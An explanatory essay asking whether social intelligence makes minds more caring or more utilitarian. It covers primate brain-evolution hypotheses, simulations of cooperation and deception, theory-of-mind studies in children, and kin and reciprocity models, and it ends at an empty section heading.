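# Does social intelligence make a mind more caring or more utilitarian?

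## What do social intelligence, care and utilitarian goals mean here?

Social intelligence is the ability to predict, understand and influence other agents. People use it when they bargain, teach, comfort and deceive, and biologists study simpler forms of it in other animals that live in groups. A long-standing question is how it shapes a mind's character. A mind that has had to live among others might come to care about them. It might also become skilled at using them, or become utilitarian, adding up everyone's gains and losses and sacrificing some individuals when that improves the total.

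A mind can become both more caring and more utilitarian. Care is a motive, while utilitarianism, in the philosophers' sense, is a standard for judging actions, and a person who accepts it may care a great deal about others or hardly at all. The word "utilitarian" is also used for at least three kinds of people who would treat a stranger very differently: someone who sees people only as tools, someone who does the most for their own group at outsiders' expense, and someone who counts every being's welfare equally. A mind described as "more utilitarian" may therefore have widened its concern for others or lost it, so the description is of little use unless it comes with an account of which change took place.

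### Ability and motive

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described social intelligence as the "ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". Another early definition was the "ability to get along with others". These differ, since a bully may manage people he doesn't get along with. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) attempts to replace such phrases with something measurable. Its definition comes from artificial intelligence research but applies to any agent, natural or artificial. An agent's social intelligence is the reward it can be expected to collect in environments it shares with other agents, averaged over different companions, positions and environments, with a weight for each.

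A score of this kind depends on the other agents present, so the same agent may do well among less intelligent rivals and badly among more intelligent ones. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo set aside generosity, openness and extraversion because people associate these traits with social intelligence, but they need not improve performance. The score measures results, so a very sociable agent that performs poorly scores low.

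They then distinguish two forms of the ability. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is the ability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards. Under these definitions, an agent can cooperate well without caring about others. Two agents are on the same team exactly when they receive the same reward at every step, as the five players on one side do in robot football. An agent that wants only its own reward can therefore be an excellent teammate, because its teammates receive that same reward. Agents can also form partnerships when they compete. In a three-player game where one player's gain is another's loss, two can combine against the third, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo observe that such allies matter to each other only "in an instrumental way". Neither form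 of social intelligence therefore shows whether an agent's motives are kind.

The narrower abilities that make up social intelligence are also distinct from care. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and a fraudster needs it as much as a nurse does. Affective empathy means being moved by another's feelings, rather than knowing what they are. It is closer to care, but someone upset by a stranger's distress may leave the room instead of helping. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, likewise separate feeling what others feel from concern for their well-being.

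These definitions don't rule out a causal link between social intelligence and care. Partner choice is selection that results when individuals choose whom to cooperate with. If individuals can tell a partner who cares from one who merely calculates, and prefer the first, partner choice could link care to social intelligence over many generations. Whether this has happened is an empirical question.

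### Care

Care is concern for another's welfare for its own sake, not for what helping brings in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives nearly the same meaning as its main definition of altruism, which is behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. A broader usage applies the word to any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. In this broader sense, a mother bear who risks her life to protect her cubs is an altruist whether or not she acts for their sake. The animal literature uses both senses, so readers have to check which one is meant.

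How much someone gives up is a poor test of whether they care. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket may ring the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He gives up nothing, but his motive may be wholly altruistic. An expensive gift, by contrast, may be given in the hope of a return. People can also have more than one motive. A driver may slow down near playing children both for their sake and to avoid prosecution, and the second motive does not cancel the first.

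Psychological egoists deny that care exists. They hold that people help others only as a means to their own good. If they were right, every mind would be instrumental, and there would be little left to ask about social intelligence. One of their arguments compares every desire to hunger. A hungry person wants food for the satisfaction of eating it, so, they argue, a generous person must want another's happiness for the satisfaction of seeing it. But some parents save money so that their children will prosper long after the parents are dead. These parents cannot be doing it for the satisfaction of seeing their children prosper, because they will not be alive to see it. Experiments also cast doubt on psychological egoism, although the controversy continues.

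### Three meanings of "utilitarian"

In everyday speech, "utilitarian" often suggests a cold user of people. Pope John Paul II, whom Kahane and colleagues quote, described utilitarianism as a civilisation that uses persons as it uses things. He had in mind a purely instrumental agent, one that treats others only as means or obstacles to its goals. The word "only" matters because using people is usually innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters who use customers to get tips and customers who use waiters to get dinner. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't use the spectator, but treats them as an obstacle.

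Such an agent need not be selfish in the ordinary sense. For example, a student who reveres James Joyce's *Ulysses* might train readers for the novel's sake and not care how their lives go. The agent can also be kind for years, as long as kindness serves its goals, and its neighbours may have no way to tell it from a caring agent.

Group-bounded maximising, by contrast, does involve care. It means maximising the welfare of one's own group while giving outsiders little or no weight. An agent's in-group is everyone it treats as a member of its group, and its out-group is everyone it treats as an outsider, so the boundary depends on how the agent behaves and can change. A group-bounded maximiser may die for other members of its group, but as Kahane and colleagues point out, sacrificing oneself for family, country or religion does not make a person impartial.

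Philosophers mean something else again. Impartial utilitarianism is the view that one should maximise total welfare, counting everyone's equally and accepting no other constraint. *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, divides the doctrine into four claims:

- One ought always to promote overall value (consequentialism).
- The value of an outcome depends wholly on the well-being of the individuals in it (welfarism).
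- A given quantity of well-being is equally valuable whoever has it (impartiality).
- The value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains (aggregationism).

A group-bounded maximiser adds up welfare as a utilitarian does, but counts only the welfare of its own group. It therefore lacks the impartiality of utilitarianism, which John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), extended to "the whole sentient creation".

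Mill spent much of his second chapter on such confusions. He insisted that the standard is the happiness of everyone concerned, not the agent's own, and that the agent must be as impartial between his own happiness and that of others as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". A minister who sacrifices his country's interest to keep his post acts expediently, but Mill considered expediency of this kind harmful rather than useful. He also answered the charge that utilitarianism makes people "cold and unsympathizing" by separating the rule of action from the motive. Someone who saves a drowning man does right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment, and most good actions are meant to benefit particular people, not the world at large. Mill conceded that utilitarians who cultivate their moral feelings but neglect their sympathies put too little weight on the qualities that make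 a person lovable, but he added that the same is true of other moralists who neglect their sympathies in this way.

If Mill is right about motives, care and impartial utilitarianism can each exist without the other. A person might love a few others deeply and reject the doctrine, while a population of egoists might satisfy it if laws made public benefit profitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* classes Mill as both a utilitarian and an egoist, and attributes to him a programme of social interventions with roughly that purpose. This classification is hard to reconcile with his own text, where he holds that every rightly brought-up person can have genuine private affections and a sincere interest in the public good.

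### Weights for members and outsiders

A simple formula makes the differences easier to see. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe an agent's preferences by

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is the agent's own payoff, x_i is the payoff of a representative member of its group, and x_o is the payoff of a representative outsider. The weight α (alpha) is how much the group member's payoff matters to the agent compared with its own, and γ (gamma) is how much the outsider's payoff matters on the same scale. Böhm and colleagues estimate these preferences from how people divide money.

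The letter u stands for "utility", which economists normally use to mean a numerical representation of what someone prefers. Any consistent agent, including an egoist, can have a utility function in this sense, so maximising one does not make the agent a utilitarian.

An agent with a positive α favours its own group when γ is below α, treats members and outsiders alike when the two weights are equal, and favours outsiders when γ is above α. Böhm and colleagues call the agent with equal weights universalist. They also name the attitudes that go with the sign of γ. When γ is positive, the agent counts an outsider's gain as good (outgroup love). When γ is zero, it is indifferent to outsiders' gains and losses (outgroup neglect). When γ is negative, it counts an outsider's loss as a gain and will give something up to cause it (outgroup hate).

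Parochialism means either giving outsiders' welfare less weight than members' or being hostile to outsiders. The two are easily confused, but most people favor their own children without wishing other children harm. Parochial altruism combines self-sacrificing help for one's own group with hostility to other groups, which in the formula means a positive α and a negative γ.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare an agent counts. In the formula, it can widen in two ways. The agent may raise γ from zero, so that the welfare of outsiders begins to count while they remain outsiders. Or it may redraw the boundary so that some outsiders become members and receive the weight α. In that case γ need not change, and those who remain outside are no better off.

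An agent can give members and outsiders equal weight without being utilitarian. If α and γ are both 0.1, the agent treats the two groups equally but values its own payoff ten times as highly as anyone else's. Impartial utilitarianism requires both weights to be 1 and a separate term for every individual affected, since two outsiders who each lose 4 matter as much as one who loses 8. An egoist, for whom α and γ are both zero, passes the test for a universalist, but only because it gives no weight to anyone else. Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that their linear form breaks down when α is exactly zero, and they warn that inferring attitudes to outsiders from what people give up for them will make selfish people look less parochial than they may be.

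### Four agents and one act

Suppose an act would give the agent 1 and a member of its group 5, but make an outsider lose 8. Doing nothing scores zero, so an agent that follows the formula acts whenever u is positive. The last column is the same except that the outsider loses 4.

| Agent | α | γ | Outsider loses 8 | Outsider loses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0 | 0 | 1: acts | 1: acts |
| Group-bounded maximiser | 1 | 0 | 1 + 5 = 6: acts | 1 + 5 = 6: acts |
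| Impartial maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 − 8 = −2: refuses | 1 + 5 − 4 = 2: acts |
| Impartial agent with a rule against harming | 1 | 1 | refuses | refuses |

The egoist and the group-bounded maximiser act the same way in both cases, and the outsider fares the same with either, but the two agents have different motives. If the agent lost 1 by acting instead of gaining 1, the egoist would score the act −1 and not do it, while the group-bounded maximiser would score it 4 and do it. The difference would be hidden again if the egoist expected something in return. An egoist who loses 1 by doing a favour but expects to get back 3 has a payoff of 2, so it will do the favour.

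Fairly mild partiality changes the verdict on the first act. When α is 1, the score is 6 − 8γ, which is positive as long as γ is below 0.75. An agent that weights an outsider's welfare at 0.7 of a member's will therefore perform the act, even though it leaves the three people worse off in total.

Hatred leads to different behaviour from neglect. Suppose an act would leave the agent worse off by 1, the member unaffected and the outsider worse off by 8. The egoist and the group-bounded maximiser both score it −1, so neither does it. An agent with γ = −0.5 scores it −1 + 4 = 3 and does it.

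The agent in the bottom row of the table wants what the impartial maximiser wants, but will not inflict a serious loss on one person to benefit others. Followers of Immanuel Kant accept constraints of this kind, and would forbid a surgeon to take an unwilling person's organs even to save five patients. No value of γ reproduces such a rule, because a large enough gain can outweigh the harm whatever weight the harm is given. To make an agent with α at 1 refuse the second act, γ would have to exceed 1.5, which means caring more about outsiders than about members. If the member's gain rose from 5 to 20, γ would have to exceed 5.25. However, Kahane and colleagues note that many non-utilitarians do not treat rules against harm as absolute, and would permit severe harm to innocents if refusing would be catastrophic.

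Kahane and colleagues distinguish two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is concern for everyone's welfare, regardless of personal closeness or group membership, and both the impartial maximiser and the rule-follower have it. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people to bring about a greater good, and only the impartial maximiser has it. Impartial utilitarianism requires both attitudes, but a person can hold either one alone, so Kahane and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure them separately.

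Psychologists had mostly relied on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known version, the harm is pushing a man off a footbridge. Willingness to push him doesn't alone show whether someone wants the best outcome for everyone, impartially, or is an egoist who regards the rule against killing as an inconvenience and sees no reason to care about the greater good.

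## Is social intelligence a means of helping others or of using them?

Social intelligence is a means of doing both. An animal that can tell what a companion wants can provide it or use it as bait. Biologists have argued since the 1960s over which use did more to produce intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and their evolution needs explaining. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's oxygen, according to McNally, Brown and Jackson's *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012). Knowing the ability's origin would not settle how people use it now, since someone may comfort a child with skills that evolved for outwitting rivals.

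### Rivals, allies and teachers

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, social intelligence evolved mainly through competition. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the hypothesis in the 1980s from an earlier proposal by Nicholas Humphrey. Primates live among companions who would take their food and mates, so an individual that outwits its companions leaves more offspring. The companions' descendants then have to be cleverer to compete.

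Tactical deception became the hypothesis's defining evidence. An animal deceives tactically when it uses normal behaviour in a setting where another animal will probably misread it, and benefits from the mistake. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee who heard a challenger coming up behind him and worked his lips until his fear grin was gone before turning round. The primatologist Frans de Waal made chimpanzee manoeuvring famous with *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), which describes the shifting alliances through which males at Arnhem zoo won and lost rank.

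Deception can look more calculating than it is. A raven may go through the motions of hiding food in front of onlookers while keeping it in its beak. As *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* explains, an animal can mislead others because it has learned how they respond, without any idea of what they believe. Deception is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) raise a more basic difficulty, which is why animals would stay together if they mostly exploit one another. A loose herd would supply plenty of victims, so by this reasoning hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture should have evolved large brains and learned to scheme, but they haven't. Scheming also tends to break groups up, so Dunbar and Shultz think it is more likely to be a result of living in large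 groups than the reason for them.

Robin Dunbar's own explanation, the social brain hypothesis, is that large brains evolved because they let animals keep large, stable groups together. Groups protect their members from predators, but the members compete for food and want to feed and travel at different times. The stress of living together can also make females infertile. Primates manage these conflicts by grooming, forming alliances and restraining their impulses. Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, credits Dunbar's 1998 review with making the hypothesis the consensus in anthropology. Dunbar measured intelligence by the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain, and social complexity by average group size.

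The skills in this friendlier-sounding theory also have harsh uses, since an alliance helps one animal against another. Cummins (2000), in *How the Social Environment Shaped the Evolution of Mind*, traces several of the same abilities to dominance hierarchies, where animals have to learn quickly what they are allowed to do, notice cheating, keep track of favours and read intentions. All of these abilities could help a subordinate stay out of trouble or a dominant animal keep its rank.

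In 2007, Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello argued that cooperation produced what is distinctive about human intelligence, though they allowed that competition may have driven primate intelligence in general. They called their account the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who had stressed collaboration and teaching. It centres on shared intentionality, the capacity to pursue a goal jointly with someone, each knowing that the other is also committed to it. People who share goals this way can divide up a task, point things out for another's benefit and teach.

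However, teaching and lying require much the same understanding, since both depend on working out what someone else doesn't know. Even if the Vygotskian hypothesis is right about what human minds evolved to do together, it doesn't settle whether people who cooperated cared about one another or only wanted to get meat.

### Diet or company?

All these accounts assume that social life made primates intelligent, but a large comparison of species cast doubt on that in 2017. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes starting the comparison because two earlier studies contradicted each other. One had found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other in species where several males and several females mate with one another, yet both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis.

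DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared 144 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). Most earlier studies had used fewer than 50. After controlling for body size and for how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life, including group size, did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit ripens in scattered places at particular times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit also supplies more of the energy a large brain needs.

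If foraging drove the evolution of primate brains, intelligent animals might have acquired social skill as a by-product. Research on self-control gives this idea some support. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species in which those with more varied diets were better at holding back an impulsive response, regardless of group size. Holding back is also useful with a partner who expects a share. But among common pheasants, those that did worst on such tests had the broader diets.

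Shultz and Dunbar (2022) replied in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* that the two sides had been measuring different things. They collected 44 published analyses. Social measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in all six analyses that tested it, but with brain size relative to body size in only 7 of 15. Leaf-eating was associated with a small relative brain size in six of seven. Shultz and Dunbar argue that controlling for body size changes the question from how much information a brain can process to whether a species has been able to grow a larger brain than expected for its body size. They also dispute the diet data that DeCasien and colleagues used.

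Their reply explains much of the conflict, but they are the hypothesis's leading defenders, and they acknowledge weaknesses in their synthesis. They combined significance levels because many papers did not report enough data to calculate effect sizes. The synthesis may be missing studies that found no effect, and some of the studies it includes share the same brain data.

In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) estimated how long species take to adapt to a new diet or mating system, and allowed for each lineage's past. Most earlier analyses had implicitly treated adaptation as immediate. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Complex mating systems tended to go with larger brains. Eating leaves went with smaller ones,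 which the researchers think may reflect the demands of a large gut more than the mental demands of finding fruit. Group size had a slightly negative effect. A doubling predicted a brain 2.7 per cent smaller over the whole history of the primates, though this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

Diet and group size may also have worked together. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, primate brains grew as species came to rely on large groups for defence against predators, but they could grow substantially only in species that switched to eating fruit. Results from other animals are just as mixed. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, found support for the social brain hypothesis in two wild populations of a single cichlid species with similar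 ecological niches but different social environments. In octopuses, squid and their relatives, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* supports an ecological explanation instead.

Another of Shultz and Dunbar's results is more informative here than the dispute over diet. They recorded which of eleven behaviours occur in each of 129 primate species and looked for those that tend to occur together. Deception fell into the same cluster as forming coalitions, policing other animals' fights, learning from others and using tools. Fathers' care for infants and help with other animals' young fell into a separate cluster. The cluster that included deception was associated with larger groups and larger brains. The infant-care cluster was associated with smaller brains, although this link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for body size.

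Marmosets and tamarins help more with one another's infants than other primates do, and their males take an active part in rearing the young. Yet they have smaller brains than their group size would predict. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence simply brings more care, though the evidence is about behaviour, and helping with infants is only one form that care might take.

Brain size is a crude measure of the ability to understand other minds. Dunbar attributes human social sophistication to theory of mind with several layers, as when Anna wonders what Ben thinks Clara wants. *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on his account, argues that the evidence for this claim is weak.

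### What evolved in simulations

Comparisons between living species cannot show what caused what, so some researchers have built populations in a computer and let them evolve. McNally and colleagues gave each simulated individual a small neural network, and every individual played repeated games against all 49 others in its population. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Half the simulations used the prisoner's dilemma, in which the cooperator pays the whole cost of a benefit to the other player, as when one animal shares food. The other half used the snowdrift game, in which both players benefit from the work, as in a joint hunt. The payoffs were:

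| Outcome of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one cooperates | cooperator 1, defector 7 | cooperator 2, defector 8 |

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. In a single snowdrift game, a player facing a defector scores 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so some cooperation persists even without repetition.

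The simplest individuals had no working network and made the same move every time. Mutations could add nodes, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory. A network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Individuals with higher scores had more offspring, but each extra node reduced the score, so a larger network was an advantage only if it improved play enough to offset that reduction. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

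Many of the evolved strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but they often waited for two or more defections before retaliating. Some individuals cooperated until the other player had defected enough times, then never cooperated again. Others cooperated at first to look trustworthy and then defected.

Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single game. At that point it was useful to distinguish cooperators from defectors, and individuals with larger networks could do so. When cooperation became common, individuals that always cooperated could do well without the burden of extra nodes. But they were easy to exploit, so defectors and false cooperators spread, and the cycle began again.

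In the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation in these populations fell somewhat as networks grew (a rank correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game it barely changed. In both games, populations with larger networks reached higher peaks of cooperation but also varied more. When cooperation was low in the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies that drove network growth were conditional but closer to constant defection than to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies drove the growth only after cooperation had become frequent.

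McNally and colleagues counted nodes, which does not show that anyone attributed beliefs to anyone else. They also did not run a purely competitive game for comparison, so their results cannot show that cooperation selects for intelligence more strongly than competition does. In an essay for Nautilus, the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman writes that evolutionary models have found that competition promotes theory of mind more strongly than cooperation does, though she does not name the models. She reasons that people who want to cooperate make their wishes easy to guess, while rivals hide theirs. Ants, termites and naked mole rats cooperate closely but are not known for high intelligence.

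The ants are weak evidence against McNally and colleagues' account, which can explain them. Close relatives can evolve to cooperate unconditionally, and an animal that always cooperates has no need to judge its partners. In their simulations, intelligence is an advantage when cooperation is valuable but the partner might cheat. That situation involves both cooperation and competition, which may be why attempts to explain intelligence by one of them keep having to account for the other.

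Extra thought can even help someone find out when cooperation is unnecessary. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* describes a model in which individuals play some prisoner's dilemmas once, anonymously, and others repeatedly. They can act on a general habit or give up some of their payoff to work out which kind of game they are in. Someone who discovers that the game is repeated can profit by cooperating with a cooperator, but someone who discovers that it is a single anonymous game earns more by defecting. The habit is the same in both kinds of game, so an individual with a habit of cooperating will sometimes cooperate where one who thought about it would defect.

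Cooperation can also create opportunities for deceivers. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a population with three types. Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators. Honest defectors never cooperate and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never cooperate, but they hide it, which lowers their own payoff.

In one version, receiving help adds 1.5 to a player's payoff and giving it subtracts 0.5, so two cooperators each gain 1 per round. Conditional cooperators mistakenly help a known defector 20 per cent of the time. If a deceiver's concealment works 80 per cent of the time, it receives help in 84 per cent of its meetings with cooperators and gains an average of 1.26 from each meeting. Deceivers therefore do better than cooperators as long as concealment subtracts less than 0.26. They then replace the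 cooperators, and cooperation collapses. With nobody left to deceive, honest defectors do better than deceivers because they avoid the losses from concealment. If concealment works only half the time, a deceiver gains 0.9 before those losses, which is less than a cooperator gains, so deception can't spread. Cooperators and deceivers can coexist if cooperators get better at detecting lies as lies become more common.

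McNally and Jackson then looked for the predicted pattern in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point for each of three cooperative behaviours: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded deception, even after the researchers allowed for the relative size of the neocortex and for how much scientists had studied each species. The records are almost all anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the test only initial support. Whatever the primate data turn out to show, their model implies that a mind can become better at deceiving because it lives among cooperators, so a history of cooperation does not guarantee honesty.

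### Does understanding others make someone kinder?

Within a species, individuals differ in how well they read one another, but the better readers aren't necessarily kinder, because theory of mind doesn't guarantee affective empathy. Someone who realises that a colleague is terrified before a presentation may offer reassurance or choose that moment to mention a mistake on the first slide.

Psychopathy is a familiar, extreme example of how social intelligence can be used to exploit people. Clinicians use the term for a pattern that includes callousness, lack of remorse and often superficial charm. A person who fits it may know what others believe well enough to deceive them while caring little that they suffer. Bullying is a more ordinary example. Some bullies may misread other people, but a ringleader who picks a victim nobody will defend, and knows which joke will keep the others laughing,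 is using a good understanding of several people. A con artist who notices that someone is lonely and offers companionship is using an understanding of emotions in a similar way.

*Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* describes a meta-analysis by Imuta and colleagues of 76 studies of children aged 2 to 12. Children with a more advanced theory of mind were more likely to act in ways that benefit others. The link was stronger in girls and in children aged six and over. Only seven of the studies included children under three, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about how the link begins.

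Individual studies have given less consistent results. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* found a link between understanding minds and prosocial behaviour in girls but not in boys. The boys understood minds just as well as the girls, but teaching staff rated them as less prosocial. An earlier study had found the link in boys but not in girls. One explanation is that understanding others isn't enough on its own to make a child help.

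The relationship may also reverse with age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, an experimenter the participants did not know asked them to do an extra task and told them they could skip it. A better theory of mind went with more helping among children but less among adolescents. Perhaps the more perceptive adolescents saw that a stranger would not hold a refusal against them, but the result does not establish that.

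### Does social intelligence amplify existing motives?

One possible explanation for this mixture is that social intelligence strengthens whatever motives a person already has. Suppose someone whose α, the weight used earlier for group members, is 0.3 can give a friend one of two presents at a personal cost of 1. One is worth 5 to the friend and the other is worth nothing. A giver who has to guess can expect to benefit the friend by 2.5, so the score is −1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.25, and the present isn't worth giving. A giver who knows the friend's tastes scores −1 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 and gives the better present. The friend benefits from the giver's knowledge, even though α is the same in both cases.

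The same calculation applies to malice. Someone whose γ is −0.3 loses 1 by insulting an outsider, and has two possible insults, one that would hurt the outsider by 5 and one that would have no effect. If they have to guess which one hurts, their expected score is −0.25, so they keep quiet. If they know the outsider's sore spot, they score 0.5 and deliver the insult. An egoist, whose weights are both zero, gains nothing from either piece of knowledge unless using it benefits them personally.

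If this is right, a better theory of mind should go with more helping among people who wish others well and more harm among people who wish them ill. The average across everyone would then depend on who was in the sample. The positive average among children would fit if most children are fairly well disposed toward those around them, and the studies that find no link, or a negative one, need not be mistaken. But a correlation between understanding and helping alone can't test the idea. Researchers would have to measure motives separately and see whether the effect of understanding changes direction with them.

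The correlation could also arise because kindness produces social intelligence. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* mentions the possibility that helpful children have richer interactions with other people and so get more practice at understanding them. Both processes could happen at once, with helpful children learning more about others and then helping them more effectively.

The amplifier idea also assumes that motives are fixed, and they may not be. A person can't be moved by a neighbour's distress without noticing it, so understanding others better may lead people to feel affective empathy more often. Monasterio Astobiza (2020), in *La comunicación bidireccional entre la cognición social y la cognición moral*, goes further and argues that people cannot do much good or avoid doing harm without knowing what others think, and that they cannot fully understand others without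 taking moral norms into account.

The first half of that argument is hard to deny. The second half is true in a less reassuring sense, because a person can understand a norm without accepting it. A swindler, for example, has to know that people expect promises to be kept in order to exploit that expectation.

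## How can natural selection produce real concern rather than calculation?

Natural selection acts on what a motive leads an animal to do, so it can favor real concern for others when that concern leads the animal to leave more descendants. The animal doesn't have to know this. *The Tripartite Theory of Machiavellian Morality* (Asao and Buss, 2016) points out that people enjoy food and sex without thinking about survival or reproduction. In the same way, a father may want only that his daughter is well, with no thought of his genes, even though fathers have this desire because it helped their ancestors' children to survive.

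But selection could also have produced parents and friends who calculate what they will gain from each act of help. To explain real concern, a theory has to show that caring can do better than calculating.

Charles Darwin thought that social feeling came first and that intelligence turned it into a conscience. Di Norcia's *Darwin On Moral Intelligence* recounts Darwin's argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect approached the human level. Such an animal could remember what it had done, compare this with what it might have done, and feel remorse. But this argument assumes the social instincts, which also need explaining, because helping others uses time and food that the helper could have used for itself.

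### Relatives and people who return favours

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed how help for relatives can evolve. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because they may carry copies of the same gene. Selection favours the help when

rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the relative gains, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the helper and the relative share a gene through common descent.

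If b is 3 and c is 1, natural selection favors helping a full sibling (r = 0.5), because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. It does not favor helping a first cousin (r = 0.125), because 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. The cousin would have to gain more than 8. The rule also accounts for sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping the queen, as *Evolution of Cooperation* explains.

Hamilton's rule looks like the formula for preferences given earlier. Under that formula, someone whose α for a sibling is 0.5 will give up 1 so that the sibling gains 3, since −1 + 0.5 × 3 is positive. But the r in Hamilton's rule describes ancestry, while α describes what a person wants, and nobody has to calculate r to love a brother. Animals rely on cues that usually pick out relatives, such as having grown up together. Because the feeling responds to the cue, parents can love an adopted child as much as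 any other.

In 1971, Robert Trivers explained help between non-relatives by reciprocity. Suppose two partners can each give up 1 in every round to give the other 3, and after each round they meet again with probability w. If both play tit-for-tat, each gains 2 per round. A partner who never helps gains 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. When w is one third, the partners meet 1.5 times on average, so tit-for-tat also gains 3 in total. Cooperation therefore holds when w is greater than one third, which is the ratio of what the helper gives up to what the partner receives. When w is one half, for example, tit-for-tat gains 4 and never helping still gains 3.

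Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings. In a simple model, cooperation can persist if the probability of knowing someone's reputation is greater than c/b, which is again one third. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* describes how people cooperate with many people besides their relatives, which reciprocity and reputation help explain. Some biologists add that competition between groups might favour those whose members help one another.

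None of this requires concern, since an egoist who expected to meet a partner again would also help, and would stop when the partner was about to move away. But if one of two strict tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they go on retaliating in turn. A more generous player avoids this by sometimes helping a partner who has just defected. In the standard model, this player forgives with probability 1 − c/b, which is two thirds when b is 3 and c is 1.

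Animals can also follow rules of reciprocity without predicting what they will get back. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse calves that are not their own. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* attributes this to two rules: help a mother who has helped you, and help any mother if some other mother has helped you. A reindeer could follow either rule just because receiving help changed her mood. She doesn't have to help for the sake of the benefits that reciprocity brings, although this wouldn't show that she cares about the calf.

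### Needing others and caring for young

People may also benefit from helping someone they depend on, even if that person never repays them. Suppose two people hunt animals that neither could catch alone. If one falls ill, the other goes hungry. Suppose the healthy hunter gives up 1 unit of benefit to help, and the sick partner gains 3. If each unit the partner gains brings the helper 0.4 through better hunting, the helper gets back 1.2, more than they gave up. Michael Tomasello has argued that early humans came to depend on one another for food in this way and so acquired an interest in their partners' welfare.

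Interdependence selects for a lasting interest in how a partner is doing, which is closer to care than keeping a record of favours. But the 0.4 falls to zero if the partner will never hunt again or a better hunter joins the camp, so interdependence doesn't explain why many people go on caring for friends who can no longer do anything for them.

Such feelings could have begun with parental care. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that mammals came to care for others when evolution modified the brain systems they use to look after themselves. According to an essay in The Montreal Review that details this account, brain circuits that made an animal keep itself fed, warm and safe came to respond to its offspring as well, then to mates and other kin. In some species, including humans, these circuits may also respond, though less strongly, to friends and even strangers. The hormone oxytocin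 has a central role because it reduces the stress response, which lets animals relax in familiar company.

The primatologist Frans de Waal traces empathy to parental care, since a mother who responded to her infant's distress would have raised more young than one who ignored it. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that human mothers could not raise their slow-growing children alone. Fathers, grandmothers and others helped, so infants who were good at engaging their interest would have received more food and protection. On her account, shared childcare favoured both concern for other people's children and an early ability to read people.

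Hrdy argues that humans combined shared childcare with the already considerable intelligence of apes. Her proposal doesn't imply that shared care makes every species that practices it clever, so it is compatible with the small brains of marmosets and tamarins, which also share childcare. Her account and Churchland's explain how the capacity for care arose better than they explain why it would persist toward unrelated adults. Once a brain can extend care to a friend, selection could still remove the tendency if it mostly benefited people who took advantage of it.

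### Why a calculating partner is a risk
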